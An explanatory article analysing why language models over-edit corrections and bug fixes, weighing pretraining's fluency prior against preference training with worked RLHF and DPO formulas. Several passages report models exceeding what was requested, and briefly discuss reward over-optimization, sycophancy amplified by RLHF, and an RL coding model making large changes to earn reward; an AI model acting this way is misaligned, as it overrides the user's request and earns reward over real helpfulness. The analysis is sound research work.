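# Why language models over-edit: preference training or the pull towards typical text

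## What is over-editing, and what are the rival explanations?

Over-editing means changing more of a text or program than the request called for. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and writing assistants, often do it when someone asks them only to correct a sentence or repair a bug. Bryant, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Grammatical Error Correction*, a survey of the field, give a typical learner's sentence with two corrections:

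- Original: I want explain to you some interesting part from my experience.
- Minimal edit: I want to explain to you some interesting parts of my experience.
- Fluent rewrite: I want to tell you about some interesting parts of my experience.

The minimal edit adds the missing "to", makes "part" plural and changes one preposition. The fluent rewrite also replaces "explain to you" with "tell you about", because English speakers more often tell someone about an experience than explain one. That last change is appropriate if the writer asked for natural English, but it is over-editing if they asked only to have the grammar fixed.

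Researchers who work on grammar correction call over-editing "overcorrection". Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, say it usually involves swapping synonyms, polishing style or rephrasing clauses where the sentence was already well formed. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, also count stray text, such as an opening remark that announces the corrected sentence. For code, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, define over-editing as a repair that works but changes more than the smallest fix requires. Their definition assumes that someone who reports a bug wants that bug fixed and nothing else changed.

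The extra changes cause problems even when each one is harmless on its own. Davis, Caines and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting open-source and commercial language models for grammatical error correction*, point out that a learner needs to see how to amend an error, and a rewrite shows only how to avoid it. A programmer has to review every changed line and can't rely on tests alone to catch a bloated repair, because it can pass them all.

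### Minimal edits and fluency edits

The distinction is older than chatbots. Most collections of learners' sentences with human corrections follow the minimal principle, and in some, annotators had to assign each change an error code. Napoles, Sakaguchi and Tetreault (2017) objected in *JFLEG* that this practice yields sentences that are grammatical but awkward. In their example, a learner writes that "people are drag to buy it". The minimal edit is "people are dragged to buy it", which is correct, but hardly anyone would say it. Their fluency edit is "people are compelled to buy it".

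They built a new corpus that allowed such changes. It holds 1,511 sentences from essays learners wrote for an English test, with four corrections of each by crowd workers. When they labelled a sample of these corrections, they counted a change as minimal if it touched one or two tokens (words or punctuation marks) and repaired an immediate error, such as a wrong tense or a misspelling. They counted it as a fluency edit if it reordered or rewrote a clause, or altered more than two tokens in a row.

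That rule sorts edits by size, but for studying over-editing it is more useful to sort them by whether the text needs them. On this basis, a minimal edit is the smallest change that removes a clear error, and a fluency edit makes acceptable text sound more natural or native.

Even so, Bryant and colleagues note that a fluent correction always contains the minimal ones, and that nobody can say exactly where minimal correction stops. What counts as an error may also depend on what the writer meant. "I like the ice cream" is wrong if the writer means ice cream in general, but right if they mean one dessert on a menu. The JFLEG workers all had the same instructions, which asked for both natural English and conservative edits. Their corrections of a given sentence differed from one another by 15 characters on average, more than the 13 by which they differed from the original. So a model that departs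 from one person's correction has not necessarily over-edited, and any measure of over-editing has to account for that.

### From base model to tuned model

The rival explanations place the cause at different points in a model's training, which runs through several stages.

Language models are first pretrained on an enormous body of ordinary text. At each position in the text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. A model that has had only this training is called a base model, and it continues the text it is given. A user can still get a correction from it by writing a prompt that a correction would naturally follow, such as a faulty sentence and then the words "Corrected version".

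Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, usually follows pretraining. Developers collect requests with example answers and train the model to imitate the answers. The arithmetic is much the same as in pretraining, but the text now consists of replies that somebody considered good.

In preference training, people or other models compare answers to the same request and pick the better one. One method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a reward model on those comparisons to score answers, then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. Another, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. In both methods, the training signal records which answer was preferred but not why, so any feature that preferred answers tend to share can become more common, whether or not it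 was the reason the judges picked them.

Some models are also trained with reinforcement learning on checkable results. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and answers that pass receive a reward. No human judges their style. But if the program checks only whether code works, a one-line repair receives the same reward as a sixty-line one, so the reward doesn't favour small edits.

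A tuned model is a base model that has had any of this further training. Developers combine and repeat the stages in different ways. If a tuned model over-edits and its base model does not, something after pretraining is responsible, but the comparison alone does not show whether the cause was SFT, preference training or reinforcement learning.

### Counting needless edits

Work on grammar relies on precision and recall. Precision is the share of a system's edits that match the edits of a human annotator. Recall is the share of the annotator's edits that the system also made. The usual summary of the two is F0.5:

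F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

In *The CoNLL-2014 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction*, Ng, Wu and colleagues (2014) report on a competition between correction systems. They adopted F0.5, which gives precision twice the weight of recall, reasoning that users forgive a checker that misses an error sooner than one that proposes a bad change.

They illustrate the scoring with a sentence that begins "There is no a doubt, tracking system has brought many benefits". The annotator changes "a doubt" to "doubt", "system" to "systems" and "has" to "have". Suppose one corrector makes only these three edits, a second makes only two of them, and a third makes all three but also changes "brought" to "delivered".

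| Edits made | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three fixes | 3/3 = 1.00 | 3/3 = 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two of the three fixes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 0.91 |
| All three fixes and one needless change | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/3 = 1.00 | 0.79 |

One swapped synonym lowers F0.5 more than one missed error does. If precision and recall had equal weight, the last two rows would switch order, with the corrector that missed an error scoring 0.80 and the one that over-edited scoring 0.86. F0.5 is designed to penalize over-editing, so a low score partly reflects it.

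Low precision does not always mean over-editing, though. *JELV* (2025), a paper on judging the validity of single edits, divides the edits that match no reference into overcorrections, which alter text that was already correct, and failed attempts to correct real errors. Some unmatched edits are valid but missing from the reference. Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz (2025), in *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction*, checked by hand a set of reference corrections that a language model had altered, and estimated that at least 5 to 6 per cent of the examples in three standard datasets have wrong annotations. A system therefore loses precision when it corrects an error the annotator missed. Low precision together with high recall does indicate over-editing, since such a system finds the errors and then keeps editing.

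Code allows a cleaner test because an experimenter can plant the error and so know the smallest fix in advance. Zhu and colleagues took 400 problems from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python tasks with reference solutions and tests. They gave each correct solution one or two small faults from a fixed list, such as a range that ends one step too late, a "less than" turned into "less than or equal", or a sort in the wrong direction. They kept a damaged program only if it failed its tests. The smallest fix is to undo the planted faults, which they call the gold repair. The functions average about ten executable lines. Half of the gold repairs change a single token, and none changes more than two lines.

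The measure built on this is excess edit distance:

E = d(output, input) − d(gold fix, input)

Here d is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions or replacements that turns one program into the other, divided by the length of the longer program. Zhu and colleagues ignore comments and formatting, and average E only over repairs that pass the tests.

Suppose a damaged function has 100 tokens, one of which is wrong. The gold fix replaces that token, a distance of 1/100 = 0.01. A model that makes only this fix has an E of zero. If it also renames a variable in nine places, it changes ten tokens, so the distance is 0.10 and E is 0.09. If it instead makes the fix and adds a 25-token check on the inputs, it makes 26 changes and the program grows to 125 tokens. The distance is then 26/125, or about 0.21, and E is about 0.20.

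E can also mislead, because it counts a valid repair that takes a different approach as excess. Zhu and colleagues had an annotator inspect 100 passing repairs with high E scores. Of the 96 that allowed a clear verdict, 79 contained unnecessary edits and 17 were valid alternatives. Three experienced developers also compared pairs of repairs, and where a majority found one more faithful to the original, the E scores matched their choice 97 per cent of the time. These results are good evidence that E measures faithfulness on short functions with planted bugs, though such bugs are simpler than faults in real software.

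The wording of the request is a more plausible cause. The basic prompt ends "Fix and complete my function", and a model could reasonably take "complete" as permission to add things. A variant adds a preservation instruction, which asks the model to keep as much of the original as possible.

### Where the cause could lie

One explanation is that over-editing comes from pretraining. A model trained to predict ordinary text gives typical wording a higher probability than unusual wording, a tendency called the fluency prior. When it writes out a corrected sentence, it generates every word anew, including the words that were fine, and at each one it may choose a more common phrase over the author's wording.

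The other explanation is preference training. If judges who compare two answers tend to pick the one that looks more improved, training rewards the model for visible improvement rather than restraint. Davis and colleagues mention two small evaluations in which raters favoured the more fluent corrections. This makes the premise about judges plausible, but it does not show that training on such judgements causes over-editing.

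Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) may be a third source of over-editing. A model trained to imitate example answers will rewrite freely if the examples do. If the training data consists of corrections and every input contains an error, the model also gets no examples of a text that it should return unchanged.

These accounts can all be true at once. Staruch and colleagues combine two of them, attributing overly fluent output both to the goal of predicting the next token and to the flexibility that models gain from instruction tuning. But the accounts make different predictions. If the fluency prior is enough by itself, base models should smooth text that needs no changes. If preference training is the cause, over-editing should appear or increase sharply at that stage, and judges should favour needless changes when both answers are equally correct. If SFT is the source, the amount of editing should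 depend on how much editing the example answers contain.

The right remedy depends on the cause. If a model can make small edits but treats "correct this" as "improve this", it needs a better prompt. That is the easiest remedy and the only one available to the users Karpo and Chernodub have in mind, who reach a model through a company's interface and cannot retrain it. If the judges reward polish, developers have to change the preference data, for instance by asking judges to mark down changes that nobody requested. If over-editing comes from next-token prediction, better preference data would not remove it, and developers would need a training objective that explicitly rewards keeping the source. However, a successful remedy does not establish the cause, because an instruction to preserve the original could reduce over-editing whichever of the three is responsible.

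## How could learning to predict text make a model over-edit?

A model that corrects a passage has to reproduce every word that the author got right. Suppose the passage contains the sentence "The rumour spread like damp", which has no errors. Once the model has written "The rumour spread like", the passage in the prompt makes "damp" more likely to come next, while pretraining favours "wildfire" because English sentences that start this way usually end with that word. According to the fluency-prior explanation, the model over-edits when the general expectation it learned in pretraining outweighs the passage.

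### Copying the source

Most language models are transformers, networks whose attention heads pass information from earlier tokens to the current position. Researchers have traced part of how models copy text to induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. If a text contains "waxwing" as the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", and later reaches "w" again, the head uses the token that followed the earlier "w" to raise the probability of "ax". Repeating this step reproduces a passage token by token, whether or not it makes sense.

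In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a different kind of induction head working alongside these. This concept-level head attends to the last token of a multi-token word and copies the whole word as a unit of meaning. They studied four base models and disabled heads by replacing their output with an average value. When they disabled the token-level heads in Llama-2-7b, the model could no longer copy lists of random tokens, but it could still translate lists of words. When they disabled the concept-level heads, translation got worse but verbatim copying did not. Two of the other models behaved similarly, but the results for Pythia-6.9b were less clear.

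They then gave the models whole sentences to copy. The intact Llama-2-7b reproduced a literary sentence exactly. With 32 token-level heads disabled, it paraphrased the sentence, changing "my comments to his lines" to the more usual "my comments on his lines". Llama-3-8b, with token-level heads disabled in the same way, rewrote a Python loop in a more compact form.

These changes look very much like over-editing, and they come from models without any preference training. However, they are individual examples, and the researchers had to damage the models to get them. They show that a model can retain the meaning of a passage without its exact wording, and must then predict the words from general patterns in text.

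### The pull of probable text

The best-known argument that these expectations interfere with exact tasks comes from McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*. A language model's task is to find an output that is probable given the input. By Bayes' rule,

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

where P(output) is the probability of the output as a piece of text in its own right. If only one output fits the input, P(input | output) is zero for all the others, and P(output) should make no difference. But a neural network's estimates are rarely exactly zero. Several candidates therefore stay in play, and the more ordinary ones have an advantage. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that a model literally computes these terms, only that its behaviour should resemble that of a system that does.

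They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven simple tasks. When GPT-4 had to reverse a list of words, it was right 97 per cent of the time if the answer was a probable sentence and 53 per cent if it was not. In another task, which is close to minimal editing, the model had to swap each article with the word before it and leave everything else alone. Given a scrambled sentence that began "It few with it to lying", GPT-4 changed "few" to "flew" and rearranged the rest into something nearer to English. In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did better overall but showed the same sensitivity to probability. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports the pattern across a range of models and tasks.

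Still, the improbable sentences in the 2023 tests were shuffled words, much stranger than anything in a normal editing request. GPT-4 is also a tuned model, and McCoy and colleagues left instruction tuning out of their analysis because they conjectured that pretraining matters more, since it lasts much longer. Their results are good evidence that models drift towards probable text, but don't show which stage of training causes this.

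### A worked example

A simple mixture shows how strong the pull has to be:

p(token) = λ × copy(token) + (1 − λ) × prior(token)

Here copy gives all its probability to the next word of the source, prior is the model's general expectation, and λ (between 0 and 1) is the weight on the source.

Some correction systems have this formula built in. *Improving Grammatical Error Correction via Pre-Training a Copy-Augmented Architecture with Unlabeled Data* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a grammar corrector that uses it because 83 to 96 per cent of the words in human corrections were the same as in the source. The network computes a new weight at every token. *Boosting Chinese ASR Error Correction with Dynamic Error Scaling Mechanism* (2023) describes a similar mixture for repairing speech transcripts, intended to avoid overcorrection. But a built-in way to copy does not guarantee restraint.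 In the grammar corrector, it raised F0.5 from 48.1 to 54.7, mostly because the system could now copy words outside its fixed vocabulary. When Zhao and colleagues left those words out of the scoring, precision rose only from 65.3 to 65.5.

General-purpose chatbots have no built-in λ, so the mixture is only a simplified description of them. As an invented example, suppose the prior gives "wildfire" a probability of 0.6 and "damp" almost none. With λ = 0.95, the model writes "wildfire" with probability 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. If a passage has 20 such unusual words, the chance that the model replaces at least one with a more typical word is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46 per cent.

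| λ | Chance of replacing a given unusual word | Chance of replacing at least one of 20 | Result if the model always takes the likeliest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3% | 46% | Keeps all 20 |
| 0.80 | 12% | 92% | Keeps all 20 |
| 0.30 | 42% | Over 99.9% | Replaces all 20 |

The calculation treats the 20 words as independent, so it probably underestimates how much the model changes. Once the model has written "wildfire", its output no longer matches the source, so the induction heads may have a weaker pattern to continue.

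### What decoding can and cannot explain

Decoding is the step that chooses a token from the model's probabilities. The two columns of percentages assume sampling, which draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. In the example, "damp" has a probability of about λ and "wildfire" has 0.6 × (1 − λ), so greedy decoding keeps "damp" until λ falls below about 0.375.

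Many systems sample at a lower temperature, which favours more likely tokens. At a temperature of 0.5, the system squares each probability and rescales the results. With λ = 0.8, this reduces the chance of replacing a given word from 12 to about 2 per cent, and the chance of at least one replacement in 20 words from 92 to about 36 per cent.

Over-editing probably doesn't come mainly from unlucky draws, because models still over-edit with greedy decoding. Goto and colleagues used greedy decoding to run three tuned models on CWEB-G, a collection of web text with few errors. Precision was 19.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 29.4 for Gemma-2-9b and 36.0 for Qwen3-8B, although each model made more than half of the annotators' corrections. Llama's score may be low partly because it added irrelevant text after the corrected sentence, but the other scores are low too.

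Goto and colleagues also sampled eight corrections of each sentence and kept only the edits that recurred. They reasoned that needless edits should recur less often, because a grammatical error can be repaired in few ways but a fluent rewrite can take many forms. When they checked this with Llama, edits that appeared in more of the eight versions tended to be valid more often. Choosing the single most representative version raised Gemma's F0.5 on the web text only from 33.0 to 33.1. The mixture may explain this, because if 92 per cent of versions contain some needless change, there are few clean ones to choose.

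For all three models, the best rule on the web text was to keep an edit only if all eight versions contained it. Precision rose to between 37.9 and 42.0 per cent, so chance explains some of the unmatched edits. Even then, about six in ten of the remaining edits matched no human correction. In the example with λ = 0.8, a given replacement would appear in all eight versions less than once in ten million times. Even with λ at zero, it would do so less than 2 per cent of the time. Some of the remaining edits are probably good corrections that the annotators missed. The models make the others consistently, which a weak pull towards typical text cannot explain in a model that is mostly copying.

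### How the request sets the weight on the source

A prior alone has little effect when the task is clearly to copy, so the explanation also has to cover how the model interprets the request. "Repeat this sentence" should push λ close to 1, and "make this sound better" should lower it. "Correct this" is ambiguous because it implies that some words are wrong without saying which.

Bayes' rule shows how much this can matter, even when the prior stays the same. Suppose, again for illustration, that the prior makes "wildfire" 100 times as probable as "damp". If the model treats the source as text to preserve, it might put the chance that a writer who meant "wildfire" wrote "damp" at 1 in 10,000. The odds are then 100 to 1 in favour of keeping "damp". If it treats the source as a rough draft by someone who often misses the right word, it might put that chance at 1 in 20. The odds are then 5 to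 1 in favour of "wildfire", and greedy decoding makes the change every time.

Some evidence suggests that models contain a setting of this kind. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) gave models a false statement, such as that the capital of France is London, then asked for the capital and told them whether to follow the statement or ignore it. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on this task, they found a single direction in the activations of one layer that separated the two modes. They then removed the instruction from the prompt and set the value along that direction by hand. The model gave the answer called for in both modes on 83 per cent of questions, compared with 95 per cent with the written instruction.

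The same direction also worked in the original instruction-tuned model and, with ten examples in the prompt, in the base model. This suggests that pretraining already creates a way of weighing the context against prior knowledge, which prompts and later training can adjust. However, the experiment was about facts rather than wording, so the direction may not affect editing.

In editing, Karpo and Chernodub found that models had low precision even when the prompt told them to return error-free sentences unchanged. Explicitly asking for minimal edits raised precision. This is consistent with the idea that the prior determines the direction of a change, from "damp" to "wildfire" and not the reverse, while the model's interpretation of the request determines whether it makes the change.

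Staruch and colleagues similarly blame both next-token prediction and instruction tuning, but only as background to their work on fine-tuning, and they do not test the claim on base models. Liang and colleagues (2025) developed a training method that rewards or penalizes individual edits. Karpo and Chernodub describe this method as aligning the pretraining objective with the minimal-edit principle, which implies that the ordinary objective conflicts with that principle.

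Next-token prediction does not lead to over-editing on every kind of training data. Older grammar correctors also learned by predicting the next token, but from pairs of faulty and corrected sentences, and they tended to change too little. Karpo and Chernodub attribute this to a bias towards copying. Goto and colleagues measured a precision of 45.0 per cent for T5, an older model fine-tuned on corrections, on the same web text where Llama scored 19.8 per cent, although T5 also writes out the whole sentence. If pretraining causes over-editing, the reason must be the kind of text that models learn to predict.

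### Text that shows a before and an after

Ordinary text may also teach models that a revision changes the original. Grammar guides, language forums and records of code changes show an original followed by a new version, and people have little reason to publish the pair if the two are identical. A model trained on such text would predict that the text after "Corrected version" differs from the original, even if the original had no errors.

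This is a conjecture about pretraining data. The nearest evidence comes from fine-tuning, where Staruch and colleagues found that precision fell when they removed the sentences that needed no correction. The conjecture would also explain only part of the problem. Most corrections in a grammar guide, and many changes to code, leave nearly everything as it was, so they could teach a model to change something every time but would not teach it to rewrite a whole paragraph.

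### What the explanation predicts

If the fluency prior is the main cause, base models should over-edit too, as long as the prompt gets them to make corrections. The cleanest test is to ask for an exact copy, because any change is then a mistake. But this request also pushes λ towards 1, so a base model that copies perfectly could still over-edit when the prompt calls for a correction.

The edits should also lower surprise, the average negative log-probability per token that a model gives a text. If "damp" has a probability of 0.001 and "wildfire" 0.6, replacing "damp" with "wildfire" lowers that token's negative log-probability from 6.9 to 0.5, using natural logarithms. In a ten-token sentence, the average falls by about 0.64 if the other tokens' probabilities stay the same. But repairing a real error usually lowers surprise too, so a test needs text that is already correct. Preference training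 could have the same effect if human judges favour predictable wording, so it is essential to have results for base models, which haven't had that training.

Finally, the changes should fall mostly on wording that is unusual but correct. Under greedy decoding, even a small λ is enough to keep a word that is as probable under the prior as any alternative. If a model still swaps one common word for another that is equally common in that position, the fluency prior does not explain the change.

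## How could preference training make a model over-edit?

Suppose someone asks a model to correct a paragraph that is missing one comma. One answer only adds the comma, while another also rewrites three sentences that were fine. If raters slightly prefer the second answer, preference training can turn that slight preference into a strong habit of over-editing.

### From comparisons to a reward

To turn raters' choices into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired choices that dates from 1952. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, give it as

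P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)))

Here x is the request, including the text to correct; y₁ and y₂ are two answers; and r(x, y) is the reward, a number for how much raters like answer y. An answer's chance of winning a comparison depends only on the gap between the two rewards. With no gap, each answer wins half the time. With a gap of 0.5, the better-liked answer wins 62 per cent of comparisons, and with a gap of 2 it wins 88 per cent.

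The reward model that estimates r is often a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. If raters pick the rewrite over the near-copy 62 per cent of the time, the best-fitting reward is 0.5 higher for the rewrite than for the near-copy.

### From a reward to behaviour

RLHF then trains the language model to maximize

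E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to request x, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under the starting model, which is normally the SFT model. E[r(x, y)] is the average reward of the answers that the model in training produces. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over those answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty for diverging. Developers include this penalty because the reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and because the model in training might otherwise settle on one high-scoring answer.

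The objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all possible answers gives probabilities that add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. DPO aims at the same solution, but Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of π and π_ref, which lets developers fit the language model directly to the comparisons. So in theory, a bias in the comparisons should affect both methods in the same way.

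Suppose, using invented numbers, that the starting model rewrites heavily 20 per cent of the time and otherwise returns a near-copy. The odds of a rewrite are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Raters favour the rewrite by 0.5 reward units, and β is 0.25. Training multiplies the odds by exp(0.5/0.25) = e², or about 7.4, which brings them to 1.85. The model now rewrites heavily about 65 per cent of the time.

| β | Factor on the odds of a rewrite | Share of heavy rewrites after training |
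|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 0.25 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 97% |

The same raters choose the near-copy 38 per cent of the time in every row, but with a small β, training nearly eliminates it. These figures describe an ideal end point that real training doesn't reach, where the objective cannot improve any further and the model can represent any set of probabilities.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used the same solution to study why tuned models agree with users' false beliefs. Their main theorem covers any behaviour that an observer can score in an answer, so it applies to heavy rewriting too. If p is the starting share of rewrites,

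change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's rewrites, m₀ is the same average over its near-copies, and Z is the average over all its answers. In the illustration, this gives 0.2 × 0.8 × (7.4 − 1)/2.28, or 45 percentage points.

The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the starting model almost never rewrites. If it rewrites once in a thousand requests, training with the same raters and β raises the share of requests it rewrites to only 0.7 per cent. Preference training can greatly amplify over-editing, but the model normally has to have learned some of it in pretraining or SFT first.

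The averages m₁ and m₀ also give extra weight to the highest rewards, so over-editing can increase even if raters dislike most rewrites. Suppose one rewrite in ten is excellent and scores 1.0 above the near-copy, while the other nine score 0.5 below it. The average rewrite then scores 0.35 below the near-copy. With β = 2, the share of rewrites falls from 20 to 18 per cent. With β = 0.25, it rises to 58 per cent, nearly all of them excellent but still over-edits if the user wanted only one comma.

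Shapira and colleagues tested the mechanism on sycophancy. For questions where the user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. They then sampled several replies from a tuned model and kept the one with the highest reward, so that drawing more samples selected more strongly for reward. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. This is good evidence that a bias in the reward predicts the direction of change, but it doesn't show whether rewards favour needless edits.

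### Raters who reward visible improvement

Raters could favor heavier edits partly because a nearly unchanged answer looks like no work. They have to compare a minimal edit with the source word by word to appreciate it, while the effort in a rewrite is obvious at a glance. If the source had no errors, the right answer is an exact copy, which is easy to mistake for a failure to respond. Raters also didn't write the text, so they lose nothing when the model replaces the author's phrasing, and they don't have to review the extra lines it adds to a program.

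The tilt could also come from other kinds of request. When someone asks for a new letter or an explanation, a fuller and more polished answer is often better. If most comparisons are of that kind, the reward model may learn to favour polish in general, including in corrections, where more polish is not better.

This remains a hypothesis. The nearest support comes from work on training models too heavily on a reward. *Over Optimization*, a chapter of Lambert's book on RLHF, describes the reward as a proxy for what users want. For example, models can learn to write long, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful. Lambert distinguishes this from memorizing the training data, because the model does get better at earning the reward, but past some point the reward and the users' interests diverge. If over-editing works the same way, it should keep growing with further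 training after the corrections have stopped improving.

Raters could equally prefer lighter edits. A rewrite has more chances to change the meaning, and a rater who takes the word "correct" literally would mark it down. Sycophancy might even favour restraint, because leaving a writer's sentences alone flatters them. Testing this explanation therefore requires measuring what raters and reward models prefer.

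If raters do reward visible improvement, a model's edits needn't make the text more typical. The model could replace one common word with another equally common one, or with a rarer one that sounds more elegant. In code, it could add checks that make a repair look thorough. Zhu and colleagues say the models they tested behaved as if the task were to produce a robust solution rather than to find the smallest patch. This is consistent with the hypothesis, but it could also happen if the models misread the request.

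### Raters who reward typical text

Raters may instead like familiar wording, not visible effort. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) examine why tuned models give such similar answers to open requests, such as for a joke about coffee. They blame typicality bias, which leads human judges to prefer text to which a base model assigns high probability, even when correctness is equal. They link this bias to findings in psychology that people like things they have met before and judge text that is easy to process to be truer and better.

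Leaving out a noise term that cancels later, they write the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y|x)

Here r_true is the answer's real value for the task, log π_ref(y|x) stands for how typical the answer is, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the exponential factor gives

exp(r/β) = exp(r_true/β) · exp((α/β) · log π_ref) = exp(r_true/β) · π_ref^(α/β)

The solution multiplies this by π_ref once more, so

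π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1+α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

If α is positive, the exponent is above 1, so training sharpens the starting distribution, making probable answers more likely and improbable ones less likely. For example, if α equals β, the exponent is 2, and an answer that was three times as likely as another of the same real value becomes nine times as likely. Among answers of equal value, this has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of 0.5.

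On this account, preference training strengthens the fluency prior. Pretraining determines which wording is typical, raters reward that wording, and preference training makes the model favour it more than before. A better reward model would not prevent this. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that a perfect estimate of what raters prefer can still contain their bias.

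The derivation assumes that the model which defines typicality is also the starting model. In practice, training usually starts from the SFT model, while Zhang and colleagues measured typicality with base models. Keeping the two apart gives

π ∝ π_SFT · π_base^(α/β) · exp(r_true/β)

In this version, preference training pulls the SFT model back towards text to which the base model assigns high probability, so it could undo some of the restraint the model learned during SFT.

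The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, but these values can't be put directly into the formula because they were estimated from the average log-probability per token, and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If raters respond to the average, the exponent for answers of n tokens is 1 + α/(nβ). With α = 0.57, β = 0.25 and n = 100, that is 1.02, compared with 3.28 if they respond to the total. An exponent of 1.02 changes little when two answers are close in probability, so raters can have a real typicality bias without causing much sharpening.

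### Does sharpening increase over-editing?

Even strong sharpening increases over-editing only where the starting model already favours a rewrite over the near-copy. Where the near-copy is the most likely answer, sharpening makes the model edit less. The table shows invented cases with an exponent of 2, where all answers have equal real value.

| Starting probabilities | Share of rewrites before | Share of rewrites after |
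|---|---|---|
| Near-copy 40%, one rewrite 60% | 60% | 69% |
| Near-copy 80%, one rewrite 20% | 20% | 6% |
| Near-copy 30%, 70 different rewrites at 1% each | 70% | 7% |

The last case matters most for long texts. There are far more ways to rewrite a paragraph than to leave it nearly unchanged, so a model can rewrite most of the time even when its single most likely answer is a near-copy. Sharpening acts on each whole answer separately, so in this case it reduces the total share of rewrites. That share can grow only if at least one rewrite is more probable than the near-copy.

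This seems to make typicality bias a poor explanation for over-editing, because a model that can see the source usually gives a high probability to copying it. But the argument depends on what raters find typical. The formula uses π_ref(y|x), the probability of the answer given the request, and a copy of the source scores well on that measure however odd the source is. A rater may respond only to how natural the corrected text sounds. In that case the bonus is α · log P(y), where P(y) is the probability of the text in its own right, and

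π ∝ π_ref(y|x) · P(y)^(α/β) · exp(r_true/β)

Suppose, for example, that a model is editing the sentence "The rumour spread like damp". With the source in view, the starting model gives "damp" a probability of 0.8 and "wildfire" 0.12. Without the source, it gives "damp" 0.001 and "wildfire" 0.6. Let α equal β again, and consider only these two words. If raters reward what is probable given the source, training cuts the chance of "wildfire" from 13 to 2 per cent. If they reward what is probable in general, training multiplies the odds of "wildfire" by 600, raising its chance to 99 per cent.

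The same bias can therefore suppress over-editing or cause it. To find out which, researchers would need to have raters compare corrections of unusual but correct sentences. For these sentences, the most likely wording given the source differs from the most common wording in general.

### Predictions

If preference training is the main cause, over-editing should increase most at that stage on requests where the SFT model sometimes rewrites and sometimes doesn't, and hardly at all where it almost always copies. An early result on a related measure counts against this explanation. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) reports that short stories by two model families became more predictable to an outside model at the SFT stage, but did not become any more predictable at the preference-training stage (DPO).

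A rise in over-editing at a later stage of training doesn't necessarily come from raters either. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a coding model with 7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning and rewarded it only for Python repairs that worked, so human taste played no part. On a separate set of 164 faulty functions, the share of repairs that passed the tests rose from 86.3 to 89.8 per cent, but the share that passed and also changed no more than the reference fix fell from 60.7 to 47.4 per cent. This is consistent with the mathematics above, since any reward increases rewriting if rewrites receive it more often than small fixes do. Ke and colleagues think the model learned to make large changes to find a correct program.

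Reward models should also give higher scores to needless edits. An experimenter can test this by comparing the score of a minimal correction with that of a version that adds unnecessary changes to the same correction. If raters reward visible improvement, the extra changes should raise the score even when they don't make the text more predictable. If raters reward typical text, the score should rise only when the changes make the text more predictable, and fall when they make it less so.

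Finally, penalising heavy rewrites should remove the over-editing that preference training added. Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest penalty that stops training from amplifying a behaviour, though they did not test it in a training run. In the first illustration, this penalty is 0.5, equal to the raters' bonus for a rewrite, and it returns the share of heavy rewrites to its starting 20 per cent. A penalty of 1.0 would lower the share to 3 per cent.

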